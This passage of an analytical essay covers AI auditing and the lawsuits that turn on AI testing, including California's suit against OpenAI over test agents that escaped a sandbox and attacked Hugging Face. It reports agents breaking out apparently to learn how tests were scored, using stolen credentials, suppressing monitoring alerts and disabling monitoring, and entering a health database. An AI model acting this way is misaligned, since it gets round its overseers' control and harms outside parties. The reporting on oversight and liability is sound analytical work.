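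The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid helps comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which auditors for some factories were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

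The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. It would also be difficult to copy for frontier AI, because random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and checking an auditor's accuracy needs a measurement that someone else can repeat. Such checks could work for jailbreak tests or the bias ratios of hiring tools, but not for a judgement about whether a model might be hiding its aims.

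Financial auditing shows how audits can fail and how inspecting auditors may improve their work. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding much of its debt. Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect the auditors' work. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors in countries that allowed the inspections issued more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors in countries that did not. SB 813 and AB 1405 let California remove bad auditors, but neither requires officials to inspect audits routinely.

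### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers of advanced models to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its main terms. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could have no major conflicts of interest. They would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the most capable models, and be entitled to reasonable answers to relevant questions.

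The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and state any disagreement with its main claims. It would have to keep genuine secrets but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including for the developer's conduct during the review. METR had done much of this a month earlier in its review of the Opus 4.6 argument, which shows that at least one evaluator can carry out the kind of review proposed.

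These terms address access and secrecy better than either California law does. They do less to make evaluators financially independent, because an evaluator with no shares in a developer may still depend on it for next year's contract. A pooled fund could solve that problem if the developers paying into it had no say over who received the money.

Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, though even that isn't always enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. For now, METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic decides whether to release the model. Amodei has separately proposed that the government be able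 to block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory outside tests.

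## Lawsuits and enforcement actions that turn on testing

Governments and injured people, unlike outside evaluators, can ask a court to make a company change its practices or pay. Several have based their cases on how a company tested its AI system, or on its failure to test it. Few of these cases have reached a verdict, so most of the accusations remain unproven.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

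In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in a supposedly sealed environment. AI agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 joined the attack, apparently more to learn how OpenAI scored the test than to steal the answers. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

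California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their usual safeguards for the tests, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

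The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not negligence. His public remarks would also fit a negligence claim, which usually involves foreseeable danger and missing precautions. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes him advising companies, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A negligence claim would compensate a victim for a past injury, and Hugging Face could bring one itself. Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI works, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

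California's unfair competition law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant monitoring of its experiments while breaking its own internal policies. To prove this, he can compare the promises with the test records. He doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

The deception claim also affects the size of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of 100,000 Californians who had read a misleading promise, the maximum would be $250 million.

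A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. In 2017, a California appeals court applied public nuisance law to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company didn't interfere with a public right. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next, so the other incidents matter to his case.

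According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. Eighty such incidents in 1,000 tests would be appalling, while 80 in ten million, most caught within minutes, might suggest that the monitoring worked. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle this, and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

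OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. His point about other labs has some factual support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own. It is weaker as a legal argument, because an industry's common practice can be careless, as in the tugboat case.

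Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. Unlike the attorney general, private groups must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss.

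Both suits are at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The most important records in Bonta's case will probably be the monitoring logs from the weeks before the attack. If they contain alerts about earlier escapes that nobody read, OpenAI will struggle to call the attack a surprise. If there are no such alerts, Bonta can argue that the monitoring was inadequate, but he will find it harder to argue that OpenAI knew.

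Florida brought a broader suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June. According to PPC Land (2026), it includes claims of negligence and strict liability as well as deception and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the defendants disregarded repeated warnings from experts while assuring users that the product was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October.

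### Rite Aid, Earnest and Pieces

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. Staff who received an alert might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. In one five-day period, more than 130 shops received over 900 alerts for the same image.

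The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it, even though the supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and that the company didn't track false matches afterwards. The agency claimed that this was an unfair practice, which is one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. This test resembles Learned Hand's comparison of harm and burden, but the FTC can bring a claim without finding an injured person.

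Staff could probably have exposed the problem cheaply by recording the software's alerts for a few weeks without acting on them. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day, one of whom is on the list. The software recognises that person 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It would average about five false alerts a day and 0.9 correct ones, so roughly 85 per cent of its alerts would be wrong.

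Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a limited pilot it had ended before the investigation began. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and required testing of any similar system it used later. The order affected Rite Aid only briefly in practice, because the company closed its last shops in October 2025.

Massachusetts made a similar allegation about lending. Earnest, a student-loan company, had scored applicants partly on the average default rate of former students at their college. The state's attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models and set up a system for overseeing them, without admitting to breaking the law. Once it had estimated applicants'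 race, the company could easily have compared approval rates, and the comparison would have pointed to the college score as a likely cause.

In both cases, the regulator treated the failure to test as part of the offence. Because both companies settled, no judge decided whether failing to test would have been an offence without the harm that followed.

A company can also face legal action for overstating what its tests show. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. To support its claim with 95 per cent confidence, the company would have needed a clinician to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

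### The testing of GPT-4o

The Raine family's suit alleges that OpenAI ran the wrong tests and allowed too little time for testing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the original complaint alleged that Altman had brought forward GPT-4o's launch, which "made proper safety testing impossible". In a separate case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation and quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

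A rushed schedule is embarrassing, but the family has stronger evidence in the allegation that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. Suppose a model responds properly to 99 per cent of messages about self-harm. Over a conversation with 200 such messages, it would respond badly at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent,

if each response were independent. Real responses aren't independent, and they may get worse as a conversation goes on. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The family's lawyers will want to know when the company first learned this.

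Daily Citizen reports an allegation that when OpenAI ran GPT-4o through the tests it later used for GPT-5, the older model handled self-harm content correctly only 73.5 per cent of the time. This would help the family prove causation, because it suggests that a better test would have revealed a problem. It is less useful for proving carelessness, because OpenAI can reply that the later tests were deliberately harder and that nobody had developed them when GPT-4o came out in 2024. The family would then have to show that a reasonable company would already have tested long conversations, which seems a modest expectation for a company whose product is a chatbot.

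In October 2025 the family changed its theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page alert about the amendment, alleges that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement before Adam's death. The family relies on OpenAI's policy documents. Its *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that the company's systems tracked Adam's decline but never intervened. The family had earlier said those systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

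TIME (2025) wrote that the new theory could increase the damages but would require the family's lawyers to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The original suit also claimed negligence and strict product liability, which don't require proof of that knowledge. If the lawyers can't prove it, their case will depend more on the argument that testing was inadequate.

OpenAI denies responsibility and relies on its scorecard. Developers may also argue that ordinary rules on defective design don't fit a language model because nobody can trace a particular answer to specific code, as the National Law Review notes. If courts accept that answers can't be traced this way, test results will matter even more, since a plaintiff who can't identify a faulty part can still cite the model's failure rate.

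The family has asked for a jury trial, and no verdict has been reported. California has begun coordinating product-liability cases against OpenAI. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described relatives still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### Tesla's crash data

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

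Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court for defective design and failure to warn. Their lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. US accident investigators had recommended limiting such use in 2017, after an earlier death, so the lawyers could argue that Tesla knew of the danger two years before the crash. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator.

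Tesla's handling of the records hurt the company considerably. The car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers, but for years the plaintiffs couldn't get it from the company. An expert they hired eventually recovered it from the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had made mistakes but hadn't tried to conceal anything. The data showed the jury what the car had detected before the collision.

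In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. Juries usually award only compensation when they think a company made an honest mistake. Punitive damages depend on evidence about what the company knew, and most of that evidence comes from the company's own files.

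### Workday and its customers' applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's intentional-discrimination claim against Workday but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated applicant screening to it. A supplier of hiring software therefore can't assume that only its customers will be held liable for biased results. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court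 that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The company denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

No court has yet decided whether the tools are biased. The early rulings addressed whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Evidence from testing will matter at the next stage, and age discrimination law gives it an unusually clear role. An employer can defend a practice that hurts older applicants if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Under a 2012 federal regulation, courts deciding what is reasonable should consider whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce the harm. An employer that never checked the effect on applicants over 40 would be at a disadvantage, even if its audits by race and sex were perfect.

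Weeks after the May 2025 ruling, Workday announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is not evidence of how the software ranked a 55-year-old applicant in 2021.

### Records that helped a defendant

An earlier Tesla trial is the clearest example involving AI. In 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a motorway near Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were seriously injured. At the trial in 2023, the plaintiffs' lawyer showed the jury an internal safety analysis from 2017 in which Tesla had identified an "incorrect steering command" as a possible problem. Tesla's lawyer replied that the analysis was a search for things that could theoretically go wrong, and that engineers had then built a system to prevent such a turn. The jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

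The safety analysis listed hazards, as any safety case should. It would have been very damaging evidence if Tesla had listed the hazard and done nothing about it. But the analysis may not have decided the verdict, since Tesla also said that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on.

Older cases about hiring tests are more conclusive. California required teachers to pass a basic skills test that Black, Latino and Asian candidates failed more often than white candidates. Several groups of educators sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the test in 2000, relying on studies that showed its content matched the skills the jobs required. Without those studies, the state would have struggled to justify the test. Some of them were done only after the test was in use, so the state won partly on evidence that a careful employer would have gathered sooner.

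Few public cases show that good testing records helped the defendant, but such records may help more often than those cases suggest. A plaintiff's lawyer who sees a convincing test file before trial may drop the case or settle for less, and neither outcome makes the news.

### When the company knew

The Ford Pinto case is the standard example of a company's own test results being used against it in court. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway, and another car hit it from behind. The petrol tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could leak in rear collisions at fairly low speeds. Improvements costing about $15 a car would have made the tank much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which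 an appeals court upheld in 1981.

If Ford had moved the tank after getting the same test results, its file would have been excellent evidence of care. A lawyer reading a frontier developer's file will therefore look for the date of each bad result, who saw it, and what changed before release. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would look good to that lawyer. Anthropic's choice of the more convenient version of Mythos 5 would need more explanation, even though the difference in test scores was small.

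A company isn't always liable for a failure it knew about. Every test of a large model finds some failures, and a company that had to fix them all before release could never release anything. If the company wrote down why it accepted a particular risk, the jury can judge that reason as well as the fact that the company knew. Ford's cost comparisons show that the company has to be able to defend its reason in front of the person who was hurt.

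### What lawyers can keep private

Companies sometimes ask lawyers to run their tests, hoping to keep the results secret. The main protections in American law are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product rule, which covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A court can still order disclosure of factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

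Neither protects the underlying facts. In the X-ray example, an engineer might write to the company's lawyer, "The software caught only 270 of 300 urgent images. Do we have to tell our other customers?" The message is probably privileged, but the plaintiff can still ask the engineer under oath how many urgent images the software caught.

Ordinary safety testing is also hard to bring under either protection, because a company would do it whether or not anyone sued. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had a security firm investigate under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, finding that the bank would have commissioned a very similar one even if it had not expected a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with the firm for such work and had shared the report with dozens of employees, its regulators and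 its accountant.

A company also has to choose between keeping its test results secret and using them in its defense. If OpenAI tells a jury that its tests prove it was careful, it can't hide those tests' unfavorable results from its opponents.

Some companies have asked courts for a broader privilege covering honest self-criticism. In 1992, a federal appeals court refused to apply one to routine safety reviews made before an accident, in a case where an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The judges reasoned that companies have strong motives to hold such reviews even without a privilege, including to avoid negligence suits.

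### Repairs after an accident

A company that fixes a problem after an accident might worry that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

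The rule protects only changes made after the injury, so it wouldn't cover the changes that OpenAI allegedly made to its policies before Adam Raine died. Many federal courts also don't apply the rule to the investigation that led to a repair, so a new test that reveals why a model misbehaved may be admissible even if the retraining that followed is not.

State rules can differ from the federal one. California bars evidence of later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection doesn't extend to strict product liability. The Raine case is in a California court and includes such claims, so the family may be able to tell the jury about the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Tesla was protected by the wider federal rule because its case was in a federal court in Miami.

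In Bonta's suit, OpenAI may itself want to bring up repairs. A judge asked to order new safeguards will need to know which ones OpenAI has added since July, and the company can argue that it has already done most of what the state wants. To counter that argument, Boone reports, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

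### Whether liability discourages testing

A company can't escape liability by avoiding tests, though it might prefer not to test if the records can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan raised this possibility, and the Pinto case lends it some support. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they had a duty to test their products. They were held liable even though none of them had tested the material's effect on the workers who used it.

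A simple example helps show when each side is right. Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would lead to $50 million in damages. A $1 million test would catch the flaw four times in five, and repairing it would cost $5 million. If the company finds the flaw and ignores it, the record of its knowledge guarantees that victims win and triples the damages. The table gives the company's expected costs if victims can always prove their case without such a record, and if they can do so only one time in five.

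| Choice | Victims always win | Victims win one time in five without a record |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw found | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw found | $14.0 million | $13.2 million |

In the first column, liability strongly encourages testing and punishes ignoring the result. In the second, a company that cares only about money skips the test, even though spending $1.4 million on testing and repairs would prevent $4 million of expected harm. With these figures, testing becomes cheaper once victims can win more than 35 per cent of the time without a test record.

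The worry is most realistic where victims can't tell that an AI system harmed them, or can't prove it without the company's documents. Rejected job applicants are usually in that position, but Hugging Face detected the attack itself and told OpenAI. Repairs can also be far more expensive than in the example. If the only remedy for a bad result is to cancel a model worth billions, a company has a much stronger motive to avoid a clear answer.

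When a company destroys evidence, a judge may let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavourable, but this penalty doesn't apply if the company never ran the test. In California, however, an applicant suing over a hiring tool can point to the absence of bias testing, because the state's rules treat that absence as relevant evidence in itself.
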